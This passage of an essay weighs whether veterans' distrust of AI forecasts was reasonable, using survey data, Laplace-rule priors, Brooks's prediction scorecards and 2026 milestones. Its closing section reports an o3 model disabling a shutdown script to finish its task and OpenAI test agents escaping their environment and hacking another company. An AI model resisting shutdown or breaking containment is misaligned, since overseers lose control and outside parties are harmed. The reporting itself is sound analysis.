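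But they may have been right about that, and their other answers don't suggest that it made them credulous. They put HLMI decades away, and their combined forecast gave full automation of jobs a 50% chance within about 122 years. Only 29% thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was more than 60% likely to be broadly correct. Some of their forecasts were too optimistic. For example, they expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee by about 2022. But they also expected AI to take about 43 years to routinely prove theorems publishable in the top mathematics journals, and it took only about ten. Even LeCun now exempts mathematics and software from his complaint that AI mostly reproduces what people already know.

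There appears to be no direct test of whether the boom made researchers overconfident. If the winters lengthened veterans' timelines and the boom shortened newcomers', both effects would widen the gap between senior and junior researchers, so the lack of a clear gap in the surveys is evidence against the two effects together. It is stronger evidence against the boom effect, because the surveys include many newcomers and hardly any winter-era researchers. About 130 of the 2016 respondents had started since 2012, by the same rough estimate used for the winter-era researchers. If these newcomers expected the wait for HLMI to be about a third shorter than everyone else did, comparing the two groups would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, but Grace and colleagues didn't publish that comparison.

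The effect on beliefs about danger is even harder to predict. A researcher who trusts that AI will keep improving might expect superhuman machines soon and be frightened, or might assume that engineers will solve the safety problems as they solved the others. Coxon's generation includes both kinds of researcher. Unless defenders of a boom effect say in advance which reaction they expect, their explanation will fit any outcome, as the lesson about consensus does.

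Even a clear gap in timelines could have other causes, since researchers who entered the field after 2012 are more likely than veterans to work on neural networks, to have studied in Asia and to work for a company that sells AI. The 2016 regression accounted for region but not for subfield or employer.

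## Was distrust learned from the winters a reasonable prior?

A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing new evidence. Researchers who remembered the AI winters had good reason to start with a low prior for any claim that human-level AI was near, whether or not the winters caused their doubt. The record of failed forecasts supported a low prior in 2012, when the image-recognition breakthrough was new, and to a lesser extent in 2020. It did not support a prior close to zero, and it was no reason to discount measured results or to assume that advanced AI would be harmless.

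### The famous forecasts

Herbert Simon made the best-known early predictions on 14 November 1957, in a talk to operations researchers in Pittsburgh that he had prepared with Allen Newell. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints them from the published text, Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Simon predicted that within ten years a digital computer would "be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition", discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics accepted as having "considerable aesthetic value". He also predicted the form that theories in psychology would take.

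Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, after forty years instead of ten. The prediction about music is harder to score. Simon told the same audience that a competent judge had already found music composed by a computer at the University of Illinois "aesthetically interesting", so a generous critic could have counted the prediction as already fulfilled. Muehlhauser (2019) found in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that old forecasts were often stated too loosely to check.

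Simon gave no date for his largest claim, that "in a visible future" machines would handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". He also warned the audience that successful programs of this kind were "still very few". When a professor asked decades later for the source of the chess prediction, Simon (1998) recommended reading the entire article to understand the reasons for the prediction. A mocking early reply in the same journal, *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, offered would-be prophets the rule "Never make negative predictions", under the name "Principle of Optimism".

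In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate this forecast by quoting it without its context. Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs that need flexible handling of rough surroundings, in some kinds of problem solving and in some face-to-face services. But a comparative advantage means only that it makes economic sense for people to do a job, not that machines can't do it. Even in context, Simon's forecast of what machines would be able to do by 1980 was sweeping and wrong.

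Marvin Minsky was more careful in 1961, when he said, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." He was 33 then and lived until 2016. In 1967 he wrote that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence "will be substantially solved". If a generation is 30 years, that forecast had failed by 1997.

The most extreme forecast linked to Minsky may not be his. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article is unreliable in other ways. Its author called Alan Turing "Ronald" and suggested that a robot barely able to get down a straight corridor could travel around the moon for months.

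Creative Computing (1984) said the computers from Japan's Fifth Generation project "are going to be intelligent". The project ran from 1982 to 1992 and cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, according to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993). Shapiro (1992), a computer scientist who had believed in the project's direction, judged at its end that it had reached its technological goals for parallel computers based on logic programming. But its applications had not shown that logic programming was better than other approaches, and the commercial uses he had hoped for were not well under way. The engineers built roughly what they had specified, but not the intelligent machines described in the publicity, so the project was a good reason to distrust publicity but a weaker reason to distrust engineers.

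### How many researchers believed the forecasts?

Muehlhauser dates the peak of AI hype to 1956–1973, but concludes that Simon, Minsky and the other optimists didn't persuade most of the people who heard them. Most early publications on AI contain no forecast of human-level machines.

The two sides met on a panel in 1961. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, described the limits of existing programs. The AI pioneer John McCarthy replied that Pierce's general picture was "almost completely false". Minsky offered several bets, including one that the IBM 704, a computer of the time, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was a little more hopeful than Pierce but thought that translation and pattern recognition might need a different type of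 computer. In 1963 Shannon wrote that the problem of machines taking over was "a long way in the future", if it ever came.

Muehlhauser also sorted a collection of 65 published forecasts of HLMI or something like it. Only five came from the earliest AI scientists before 1971. Another 41 came from a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s or from a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. David Waltz, who had left MIT for Illinois during the first winter, made one of the few forecasts from the years between. In 1988, as the second winter was beginning, he estimated when computers would match the processing power of the brain. Living through one winter and seeing the next begin evidently didn't stop him from making this kind of forecast.

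So the familiar record of failure comes from a handful of people, whose forecasts are famous partly because they failed. A veteran who remembered the whole field promising human-level AI by 1980 was remembering Simon's forecasts more than the field's.

Muehlhauser also asked how hard it would have been to see through the hype at the time. He guesses that he might have believed the optimists if he had spent less than 15 hours on the subject and talked mostly to them. After more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have agreed with Shannon and Pierce. He admits that hindsight makes this impossible to know. But Shannon and Pierce formed their doubts by looking at what the programs could do, more than a decade before any winter, and people in 2012 or 2020 could use the same method.

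### What past predictions have in common

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analyzed a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range. The predictions varied widely, and even experts often differed by fifty years. The most common prediction, whatever the year of the forecast, was that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away, and 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead. One explanation they discuss is that such a date is soon enough to make the forecaster's work seem relevant, but late enough that a wrong prediction won't embarrass the forecaster during their career.

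They also found that the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed followed a similar pattern to the rest, and suggested that recent forecasters might be making the same mistakes. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the failed group couldn't include long-range predictions, however bad they were. For example, a prediction from 1970 could only have failed by 2012 if its date was less than 42 years away.

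Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts came from a spreadsheet error. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) found that they had misread a column recording whether a prediction relied on expert judgment as a record of whether the forecaster was an expert. Rodney Brooks, for example, had ended up in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with the correction. When Armstrong sorted the forecasters properly, 27% of the predictions by AI researchers were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 54% for researchers in artificial general intelligence and 47% for futurists. The samples are small, but they suggest that ordinary AI researchers were less prone to predict human-level AI in about twenty years than the people who talked most about it.

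The database also shows little relation between forecasters' ages and their predictions. According to the Maes-Garreau law, people predict that an exciting technology will arrive just in time for them to benefit from it. Armstrong and Sotala estimated the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* gives a correlation of −0.017 between age and the predicted wait for human-level AI in a version of the same data. If age or the winters had made forecasters more doubtful, the older ones should have predicted a longer wait, and they didn't. Two opposite tendencies could have cancelled out, though, if some older people hoped to live to see human-level AI and others had learned not to expect it. People who publish forecasts also aren't typical researchers.

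Armstrong and Sotala had expected poor forecasts, because research on expertise shows that experts judge best when they quickly find out whether they were right. Someone who predicts HLMI in 2040 may never get that feedback, unlike someone who predicts rain for tomorrow. Confident doubters have the same problem. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI among its five cases, so it counts a critic's claims as predictions too.

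Researchers who worked through the winters did get feedback on shorter-term promises, such as whether a product would sell or a vehicle would drive, so their experience should make them better judges of those. Researchers have also done reasonably well on some shorter-term questions. AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* gives the experts some credit for predicting which areas would advance fastest, although text generation and coding improved faster than they expected.

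### Turning failures into odds

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the chance of an event from nothing but past successes and failures. After *S* successes in *T* trials, the chance of success in the next trial is

(*S* + 1) / (*T* + 2).

The rule assumes that each trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that every possible value of this chance is equally likely at the start. In effect, it adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count.

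Suppose every year since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop counts as a trial. By 2012 researchers had failed to build human-level AI 56 times, so the rule gives a 1/58 chance of success in the following year and a 57/58 chance of failure. If they fail again, the chance of failure in the year after that is 58/59, and so on. The chance of failing for 14 more years is

57/58 × 58/59 × … × 70/71 = 57/71,

because everything between the first numerator and the last denominator cancels. The chance of success by 2026 is therefore 14/71, or about 20%. The same calculation for the 38 years to 2050 gives 38/95, or 40%.

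So even someone who judged AI only by its record of failure had no basis in 2012 for putting the odds near zero. By 2020, after eight more years of failure, the rule gave about a 20% chance by 2036 and 32% by 2050.

The length of a trial can affect the answer. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine two seismologists who have seen no earthquakes in ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and calculates a 2/3 chance of another quiet decade. The other treats it as ten one-year trials and gets 11/21, or about 52%. To remove the dependence on trial length, Sevilla and Erdil suggest that after *T* years without an event, the chance of another *t* years without one is 1 / (1 + *t*/*T*). This hardly changes the AI example, because 56 one-year trials are already many. The chance of AI is still 20% by 2026 and 40% by 2050.

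A more serious problem is that Laplace's rule starts out far too optimistic. It implies that researchers had a 50% chance of building artificial general intelligence in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten, as Davidson (2021) points out in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that quickly, so the rule's later estimates are also too high.

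Davidson keeps the idea of repeated trials but chooses a more realistic chance for the first year. If that chance is 1/*N*, then in his preferred version the chance for the next year is 1/(*N* + *n*) after *n* failures, and the chance of success at some point in the next *t* years is

*t* / (*N* + *n* + *t* − 1).

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. Davidson favors values between 100 and 1,000, with 300 as a central estimate. The table applies the formula from each date.

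| Chance in the first year | By 2026, judged in 2012 | By 2050, judged in 2012 | By 2036, judged in 2020 | By 2050, judged in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 40% | 20% | 32% |
| 1/100 | 8% | 20% | 9% | 16% |
| 1/300 | 4% | 10% | 4% | 8% |
| 1/1,000 | 1% | 3% | 1% | 3% |

A doubter in 2012 could therefore reasonably have put the chance of HLMI by 2026 at a few percent. But the failures contribute little to such a low figure. With a first-year chance of 1/300, 64 years of failure lower the annual chance only to 1/364. Davidson concludes that anyone whose estimate for 2036 is well below 5% must be relying mainly on a belief that the task was extremely hard to begin with. That belief may be right, but a veteran would need to defend it with arguments about intelligence and computers, not just memories of failed promises.

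Calendar years are also a crude measure of effort. When Davidson counted researchers' working years instead, his central estimate for 2036 rose from 4% to 8%. When he counted the computing power used to develop AI, it rose to 15%, because he expected computing power to grow quickly, which would mean many trials in a short time. His overall estimate was about 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%. Someone who held to 1% in 2020 needed a reason to think the rapid growth in researchers and computing power made little difference.

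These models leave out most of what researchers know about AI. They use the same chance of success for each trial and exclude evidence about how close the field is, which Davidson acknowledges may be the most important evidence. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of his model, rejected the model as "useless" because AI research had no clear first trial. That objection is a fair reason not to trust any exact percentage, but it doesn't justify putting the chance near zero, which is also a percentage and needs support.

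In Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the median respondent to their 2012–13 survey gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040. Laplace's rule gives 15% and 33%, so the respondents were more cautious than the rule about 2022 but much more confident about 2040. The model with a first-year chance of 1/300 gives only 7% by 2040. The respondents may have had good technical reasons for their confidence, but a skeptic was entitled to ask for them. Of the 170 responses, 72 came from people at conferences on artificial general intelligence or its impacts.

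### What an announcement is worth

Distrust of hype is largely a response to announcements. Suppose companies make a bold claim 90% of the time when a breakthrough is real and 60% of the time when it isn't. A bold claim then multiplies the odds that the breakthrough is real by 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5. A listener who thought the breakthrough had a 10% chance of being real (odds of 1 to 9) would raise that to about 14% (odds of 1.5 to 9). Where exaggeration is this common, people are right to give announcements little weight.

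Five independent claims would multiply the odds by about 7.6, but five companies repeating one another provide little more evidence than a single claim would.

Now suppose an outside group gives the system a test that its developers haven't seen. A system passes 90% of the time if the breakthrough is real and 5% of the time if it isn't. A pass multiplies the odds by 18, which raises the listener's probability that the breakthrough is real from 10% to 67%. Dismissing a pass as more hype would be a serious mistake even if the company had exaggerated every earlier product, because the test doesn't rely on the company's honesty and a false breakthrough would rarely pass it.

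The same arithmetic applies to skeptics. If veterans dismiss 90% of false breakthroughs and 60% of real ones, a dismissal lowers the odds that a breakthrough is real by a factor of only 1.5. Their doubt would be no more informative than the companies' enthusiasm unless they also explained what was wrong with the system.

A test result is strong evidence only about the ability tested. Deep Blue proved that a computer could beat the world chess champion, but its win was much weaker evidence about whether computers could do other kinds of work. By 2020, as Conversable Economist notes, programs could also beat a table of five leading players at no-limit Texas hold 'em poker. A skeptic could accept both results and still think HLMI was far off. Treating 2020 as if it were 2012 was less reasonable, because by 2020 systems that learned from data had succeeded at many tasks that earlier programs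 had failed at. Conversable Economist was doubtful about human-level machines but conceded that overoptimism in 1957 "does not prove that similar optimism at present would be without foundation".

### Two collapses are weak evidence

The funding collapses add less to the case for doubt than the failed forecasts do, because there were so few collapses. If each boom is treated as a trial, Laplace's rule gives a 3/4 chance that the next boom will end in a bust, based on two busts in two booms. If Haigh is right that the first winter never happened, one bust in one boom gives 2/3. With no history at all, the rule would give 1/2. The collapses also weren't independent, since DARPA was a major sponsor before both, and researchers in both periods relied heavily on hand-written rules and logic.

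Veterans saw many failures besides the two collapses, including machine translation, the Fifth Generation project and DARPA's self-driving vehicle. These failures make their distrust of product schedules more reasonable. But several of these projects also depended on the same rule-based methods, so veterans learned much the same lesson from each of them.

A market can also collapse because buyers are disappointed, even if the technology hasn't reached its limits. In the transcript of the 1984 panel by McDermott and colleagues, Roger Schank feared that companies would turn against AI even though "it may be that AI is capable of producing things" and might simply need "more years than anyone expected". A customer who can wait only five years will stop paying for a technology that needs fifteen. Customers did find real technical faults in expert systems, so the bust was some evidence against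 writing intelligence down as rules, but much weaker evidence against machines that learn.

For the same reason, researchers who lived through the expert systems bust may have seen an unrepresentative sample of AI. Fred Jelinek's group at IBM saw statistical speech recognition succeed during the same years. In 1992, an expert systems engineer and a member of Jelinek's group could have given honest but opposite answers about how often ambitious AI projects worked. The bias could run either way in 2012, since neural networks had also disappointed people more than once by then. Researchers who arrived after 2012 also have a biased sample, because they have mostly seen one method succeed.

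### The reference class problem

Anyone who uses the past to estimate the chance of HLMI must decide which past cases resemble it. These cases are called a reference class, and choosing a different class can change the estimate.

Davidson tried several classes. One contained ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to develop. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, and estimated from them a first-year chance of at least 1/3,000 and perhaps as high as 1/50. Another class contained notable mathematical conjectures, which mathematicians had resolved at a rate of about 1/170 a year. A third contained inventions that transformed work and society, which are so rare that he put the first-year chance below 1/130.

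The results vary widely. A first-year chance of 1/3,000 implies about a 0.5% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2036, while 1/50 implies 12%. The reference classes are also biased. Davidson acknowledges that a list of successful fields leaves out those that failed, and he tried to adjust for this in his more conservative estimate.

The estimate also depends on the start date. Someone could argue that serious attempts began only in about 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. With a first-year chance of 1/50, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the estimate for 2036 from 12% to 19%, because the earlier failures no longer count. In 2012 an enthusiast could have chosen an even later start, the beginning of deep learning, which left very few failures to count. A veteran could fairly have replied that promoters of every boom say their method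 is different. Neither could have settled the disagreement by counting failures, because they disagreed about which failures were relevant.

Many skeptics naturally judge claims about advanced AI by past forecasts of human-level AI, all of which had failed when their dates passed. But any forecast of an invention will fail if its date comes before someone builds the invention. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years. By 1996 his forecast was 29 years overdue, and Laplace's rule, applied to 39 years of failure, gave a 1/41 chance of success in 1997, the year Deep Blue beat the world champion.

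The chess example also suggests that forecasters tend to set their dates too early. Simon allowed ten years for chess, and it took four times as long. Stretching his 1960 forecast about human work by the same factor would move it from 1980 to 2040. One example can't establish that factor, but a record of late arrivals is a reason to expect delay, not to conclude that something will never happen.

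### Small chances of serious harm

The dangers of HLMI matter even if HLMI is unlikely. Suppose someone in 2020 accepted a 4% chance of HLMI by 2036 and thought that, if it arrived, it would have a 10% chance of killing everyone by that date. The combined risk is 0.4%. With nearly 8 billion people alive, that amounts to about 31 million expected deaths.

A skeptic could object that, by this sort of calculation, an imaginary disaster with large enough stakes would justify almost any expense. That is a good objection to acting on an invented one-in-a-billion risk. It is less persuasive at one in 250, for someone who accepts the two estimates behind that figure. A better objection is that early work on a distant danger may do no good, because nobody yet knows what the machines will be like. In 2012 that was a reasonable argument against a large safety program, but a weaker one against paying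 a few people to study the problem.

Some early researchers took the danger seriously even though they thought human-level machines were a long way off. Müller and Bostrom report that Donald Michie's 1972 poll asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered thought the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. About three-quarters of the poll's respondents put human-level machines more than 20 years away. Unless the two questions drew very different respondents, some of that group must have thought the risk was substantial or worse.

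### The genetic fallacy

Rejecting a belief as false because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Two examples are "You only doubt HLMI because you lost a grant in 1988" and "You only fear it because you have read too much science fiction". Dreyfus's background in phenomenology likewise didn't make his criticisms of 1960s AI wrong.

The origin of a belief matters when other people have to take it on trust. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is sometimes right, but nobody should rely on it, because it would show 20 degrees whatever the weather. Likewise, a person's belief is a poor guide if they would have held it even if it had been false.

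Whether winter-era distrust is evidence about AI depends on how a researcher acquired it. Someone who compared forecasts with results for thirty years would have become more trusting if the forecasts had come true, so that person's distrust is some evidence about forecasts. But the American cuts of 1973 stemmed from worries about the military, and a researcher embittered by them would have lost the money however promising AI was, so that distrust is not evidence about AI. Nor is a young researcher's confidence if it comes from a generous salary that investors would also have paid during a bubble.

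Finding that a belief has an unreliable origin removes a reason to accept it but doesn't give a reason to believe the opposite. If a veteran's doubts turn out to be only resentment about a lost grant, a listener should ignore them and return to the odds of HLMI that the other evidence supports, without raising those odds further.

The origin of a belief matters much less when the person gives reasons that others can check. Armstrong and Sotala suggest judging predictions by non-experts without knowing who made them, or at least asking whether the same prediction would be more convincing from the Archbishop of Canterbury or Warren Buffett. Readers could similarly imagine that a first-year student had written Bundy's essay. His argument about kinds of intelligence would be just as strong, but his remark about having lived through too many hype cycles would lose its force. Bundy has seen many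 promises about products tested, so his experience deserves considerable weight on whether a company will deliver one on time, but much less on whether people could control a superhuman machine, since nobody has ever seen one.

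## Which of the skeptics' predictions held up, and who changed their mind?

Skeptics have been most wrong about mathematics and programming, where AI systems now do work that many researchers expected to be decades away. Their predictions about robots and driverless cars have been much more accurate, and sometimes even too optimistic. By early December 2026, neither the market crash that some skeptics predicted nor the catastrophe that many of them dismissed had happened, but this is weaker evidence about who was right than it may seem.

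### Rodney Brooks's scorecards

Few skeptics attach dates to their doubts, but Brooks published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight on 1 January 2018, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In the January 2026 review, he wrote that they "held up pretty well, though overall I was a little too optimistic". In mid-2026, he scored seven more predictions before their dates had arrived, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, which left 19 open.

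Much of the list is predictions that something would happen no earlier than a given year. These are easy to get right because they come true even if the thing never happens. Six of the seven that Brooks scored early were of this kind. The seventh, that companies would be flying tourists on suborbital trips more than once a week by 2026, failed. Somebody who wrote "not before 2028" beside every item in 2018 would have matched many of Brooks's successes without any knowledge of robotics.

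Brooks deserves more credit for predictions when other people publicly expected the opposite. He kept a chart of twenty forecasts about self-driving cars that senior executives made around 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none of those had come true. Brooks had also sat on the Stanford panel that in 2016 expected self-driving transport to be commonplace soon, so his own predictions were more accurate than his panel's.

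| Brooks's prediction in 2018 | What had happened by mid-2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities no earlier than 2028 | Waymo, the leading service, ran in five cities in 2025 and planned ten for 2026 | Almost certain to hold |
| A driverless taxi that goes anywhere within its area of a major US city no earlier than 2032 | Waymo had something close to this in San Francisco by January 2025, with remote human help | Too pessimistic |
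| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning between 2023 and 2027 | Large language models took off in 2023 | Right date, but the models are deep learning |
| A conversational agent with long-term context in use in 2025 | Brooks found the agents fluent but still lacking long-term context | Too optimistic, in his judgment |
| A laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home no earlier than 2026 | No demonstration | Held |
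| Robots that carry packages from the van to inside the front door no earlier than 2028 | No plausible demonstration | Almost certain to hold |
| Robots that give elderly people several kinds of physical help no earlier than 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one kind | Almost certain to hold |

Two of these results are less favorable to Brooks than his own scoring. He doesn't accept that Waymo proved him wrong about taxis, because people still help its cars remotely. That help does matter. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, stationary Waymo cars blocked intersections while they waited for staff to confirm what to do. But in mid-2026 Brooks agreed to count services with remote operators for his fifty-city prediction. If the same standard applies to taxis, his 2032 date was about eight years too late, although he can fairly say that Waymo is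 still more limited than a human driver in where it stops.

The other is his prediction about the "next big thing". Brooks admits that he was "lucky on that date" and had no idea it would be language models. At the start of 2023 he still thought it might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. He says language models are built from the same kind of network as earlier deep learning, with many more layers. Probably the most important mistake on his list was expecting the field to move on from deep learning, which grew instead.

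Brooks's list contains no predictions about mathematics or programming, the areas where AI has advanced fastest, so it can't include wrong predictions about them. His good record on machines that move about in the world is weak evidence of how well he would have predicted progress in those areas.

### What AAAI's survey found

By 2025, many researchers shared Brooks's view of the hype. That year AAAI published a report on the future of AI research by 24 experienced researchers, and Brooks chaired its chapter on public perceptions of AI, according to Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*. The chapter used the Gartner hype cycle, a curve on which expectations for a technology rise to a peak, collapse, and then recover as people learn what it is good for. Someone who places AI near the peak is therefore predicting disappointment, but may still expect AI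 to succeed eventually.

The panel also surveyed AAAI's wider community. According to AAAI (2025), 475 people answered, about 20% of them students. 67% worked mainly for universities and 19% for corporate research laboratories. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* adds that 53% were in North America. In earlier surveys, graduates of universities there had given the latest dates for HLMI.

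The best-known result, reported in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, is that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. In *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the chapter that Brooks chaired, 79% of respondents said that perceptions of AI's abilities didn't match reality. Ninety percent thought the mismatch was hindering research, and 74% said this was because hype was steering the direction of research.

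Veterans can't account for a majority that large unless they dominated the sample. Even if a quarter of respondents had started before 1990 and all of them were doubtful, 68% of the others would also have had to be doubtful for the total to reach 76%. But people chose whether to take part, and a survey run alongside a report about hype may have attracted people tired of it.

The 76% figure is also hard to score. Respondents were judging a method, so someone could expect AGI by 2035 through some new idea and still answer "very unlikely". It is also unclear what counts as a "current approach". If a language model with a new kind of memory reached AGI in 2029, some would say that scaling had worked and others that it had needed something more. Nobody has built AGI yet, so the majority has not been proved wrong, but it made no dated forecast that could have failed by now.

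### What AI could do by late 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which he found with the company's AI, Claude, is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct, after volunteers had confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis and several independently written programs had accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran a separate check of all 175,187 files and found no errors.

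This makes much of the earlier doubt out of date, including the 2016 forecast that AI would need about 43 years to prove publishable theorems routinely. The leading models also no longer fit Alan Bundy's 2017 argument that AI systems excel at one thing and fail at everything else. Rubinstein used Claude's programming tool to check a proof that Claude had helped to find.

In January 2026 Brooks wrote that a language model produces something that "sounds like an answer" rather than answering a question directly. When he once asked ChatGPT how to do something on an Apple computer, it gave him convincing names for functions that didn't exist. That weakness matters much less when a program can reject every wrong step. The proof also supports Brooks to some extent, because he predicted that language models would become useful once developers surrounded them with controls, and a proof checker is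 a very strict control. But he also wrote that more training doesn't necessarily make the models better, and it has helped a great deal in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

Younger skeptics underestimated the technology too. In 2021 Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and others popularized the phrase "stochastic parrots" for language models, which they described as stitching together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning. The reactions Torres (2026) collected in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* include a post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson headed "The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis". The phrase is now a poor guide to what the models can do, though people can still argue about whether they understand anything.

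An expert guided Claude for months, so the proof isn't evidence that AI can replace mathematicians. But Torres also cites a *Quanta* report on 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026, most of which came from a single prompt.

Progress in software has been similar. The evaluation group METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes skilled people. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In January 2026 the best measured model had a time horizon of about five hours. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the time horizons of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and their doubling time at about 3.6 months.

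Models did worse when success depended on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary work. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, benchmark-based estimates of task length are 33 times those OpenAI finds in its own research and 41 times those Google finds. Those ratios are a good reason not to read 27 hours as a day of unsupervised office work. They don't show that progress has stopped, since a model can improve quickly on both measures and still be much better at tidy tasks.

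The pattern fits Melanie Mitchell's 2021 warning very well. She cautioned against assuming that whatever people find hard must be hard for machines. By late 2026 AI had helped settle one of the most famous problems in mathematics, while Brooks had yet to see a home robot that could handle a single step in a cluttered house. Mitchell's warning that success at a narrow task need not lead toward general intelligence has held up less well. Developers first trained language models only to predict text, and the models turned out to be useful for a very wide range of work.

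Brooks expects robots' hands to remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He has a commercial interest, because his company sells warehouse robots on wheels. But leaders of several companies that build humanoid robots, who have the opposite interest, have told the *Wall Street Journal* that their industry is overhyped.

### Is there an AI bubble?

Brooks doubts that the next decade's results will repay the money now going into AI and robotics, and Yann LeCun has warned of a bubble. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has much higher hopes for the technology, but in August 2025 he agreed that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI. That October, the Bank of England warned that AI companies' share prices could fall sharply. Believing in a bubble is therefore weak evidence that someone doubts AI or has an outlook shaped by the AI winters.

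Investors can lose money on a technology that works. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on data centers that last five years, and its AI completes a billion jobs a year. If the company makes $3 on each job after running costs, it earns $15 billion over that time, a profit of $5 billion. If competition cuts that $3 to $1, it earns $5 billion and loses half its investment, although the AI has done the same work. Something like this happened to many internet companies. The Nasdaq share index fell by more than three-quarters between March 2000 and October 2002, and Amazon lost over 90% of its value at one point, while the number of people using the internet kept growing.

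A crash in 2027 would therefore support the people who warned about investment, but not those who said the models couldn't reason. It could still slow progress, because training the largest models costs billions of dollars. Forecasts of a later date for HLMI might then come true for a reason that has little to do with how hard the problem is.

In his scorecard of 1 January 2024, Brooks warned that another AI winter might be close. No crash had come by early December 2026, and Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public with great success. His warning now looks premature, although he said only that a winter might come.

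Timing a crash is difficult even for someone who is right that prices are too high. When Brooks wrote his 2018 list, Bitcoin cost about $13,000, which seemed insane to him, and he nearly predicted when it would fall to $200. He left the prediction out because he knew nothing about pricing cryptocurrency, a decision he calls wise. His knowledge of robots gives him equally little special insight into the price of AI shares.

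### Was AI dangerous?

No AI catastrophe has happened, but this is very weak evidence for skeptics about risk, because hardly anybody expected one by now. Suppose that in 2017 a worried researcher gave a 2% chance of catastrophe by the end of 2026 and a skeptic gave none. Both expected no catastrophe, the researcher with 98% confidence and the skeptic with certainty, so the outcome barely favors the skeptic. The Stanford panel's 2016 statement that AI was no "imminent threat" has held up if it meant a threat to humanity within a few years, though that was the easiest part of the argument to get right.

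Narrower claims are easier to test, such as LeCun's argument that AI would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in. In 2025 Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of mathematics problems and warned it that the computer would shut down partway through. In some runs the model disabled the shutdown script and carried on. Nobody had deliberately built in a survival instinct, and the behavior is consistent with Stuart Russell's argument that a machine can't reach its goal once it is switched off. A skeptic could reply that the model was only finishing its work and that better instructions or training would fix the problem. That may be true, but developers would still have to fix it, and LeCun had suggested that the problem would not arise by itself.

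In 2017 Brooks dismissed the fear that AI might try to destroy people, but in March 2025 he predicted that developers would need to build mechanisms around language models to keep them "boxed in". He said most of these mechanisms did not exist yet. Sixteen months later OpenAI's test agents got out of their closed environment and hacked another company. Brooks was thinking mainly of false or foolish output rather than escaping agents, but his low opinion of language models led him to expect a real problem with controlling them.

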